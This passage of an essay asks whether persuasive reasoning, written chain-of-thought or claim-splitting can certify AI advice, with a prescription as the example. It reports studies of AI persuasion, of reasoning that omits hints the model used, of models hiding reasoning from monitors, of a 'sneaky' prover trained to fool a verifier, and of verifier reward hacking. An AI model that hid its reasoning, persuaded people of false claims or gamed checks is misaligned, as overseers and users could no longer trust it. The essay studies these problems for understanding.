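Advice usually comes with reasons, but convincing reasons don't certify it, because skilled persuaders can also convince people of false claims. AI systems are now very skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the experts picked their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to charity.

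The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This should worry anyone who relies on reasons as evidence, because a reader can't check many facts as fast as they arrive. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make their statements less accurate.

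Persuasion, unlike proof, can lead a listener to accept false claims as well as true ones. Suppose half of the claims she hears are true, and she accepts 80% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. Then 57% of the claims she accepts are true. If the speakers become so persuasive that she accepts 95% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones, the share falls to 51%, and her conviction is almost no evidence that a claim is true. A sound checker accepts no false claims, so 100% of the claims it accepted would be true, even if it rejected most of the true ones.

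### What a model's written reasoning shows

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a checker can test every step, as in a Lean proof, the reasoning is a certificate, and it doesn't matter how the model really found the answer. Nobody has such a checker for an argument about a patient's skin condition. Readers instead treat the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its decision, so it matters whether that account is accurate.

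A model's written reasoning is often incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints at an answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning justified the answer without mentioning the hint.

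The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models solve more hard problems without writing down any reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute still thinks no other method can fully replace reading a model's reasoning. Any fault it exposes, such as a misread age or a stated plan to deceive, is worth taking seriously. Reasoning with no visible faults is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a model can leave things out.

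### Splitting a prescription into claims

People who are more hopeful about certificates can answer that most advice is a bundle of smaller claims, many of which somebody can check. Debate between AI systems relies on a similar idea. For the acne gel, the bundle might look like this:

| Claim | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|
| The list allows this gel, strength and frequency | A program |
| The treatment guideline recommends it for moderate acne | A program, once doctors have put the guideline into formal rules |
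| Her spots are acne of moderate severity | A dermatologist, though another may disagree |
| Her record leaves out nothing important | A physician who asks and examines, or a pregnancy test |
| She prefers this treatment to the alternatives | She does, once she knows what they are |

I think this answer is partly right, and the table shows where it helps. Physicians who no longer have to check doses can spend their time on the photographs. The remaining risks can also be measured one at a time. Suppose that, among prescriptions that pass the program's tests, the app misjudges the skin in at most 3% and the record lacks something important in at most 2%. Then at most 5% go wrong for either reason, whether or not the two errors tend to occur together.

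But the split into claims also needs checking, and no program can do that. The table might omit a claim that matters, such as that she isn't about to start another medicine. And even if all five claims are true, they prove only that the gel meets a definition of "right treatment" that doctors have agreed on. Guidelines describe what works for typical patients, and she may not be typical.

### Training models to give checkable answers

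Models don't automatically write answers that are easy to check, so researchers have tried to train them to do so. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes one method, which builds on a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. The researchers then retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeat the cycle.

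Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. People who had little time to check each solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's, because it had learned to hide its mistakes better. A model trained only to be correct solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions harder to check. The researchers call this trade-off a legibility tax.

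This verifier is not a checker in the sense of a certifying algorithm, because it has no proof of soundness and has learned to resist only the tricks that one sneaky prover discovered. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead kept the checker fixed and trained a small model to satisfy it. Their main example is the greatest common divisor, where the model must return the multipliers along with the answer. After ordinary training, almost 99% of the model's answers were right, but only about 60% came with a valid proof. Showing the model the intermediate steps of Euclid's method during training raised the share with valid proofs to about 96%. The failures did not affect soundness, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

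Later work has extended learned verifiers to harder mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) trained one model to find gaps in proofs written in ordinary language and another to write proofs that pass the first model's checks. A model also tested whether the reported gaps were real, because the verifier could otherwise earn rewards by reporting false ones. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam for undergraduates.

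All of these methods need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones during training, such as an answer key, a fixed checker or expert graders. For the acne gel, the nearest substitute is whether physicians agree. If a verifier learned from their reviews, a prover trained against it would get better at writing prescriptions that physicians approve, including wrong ones whose faults they miss.
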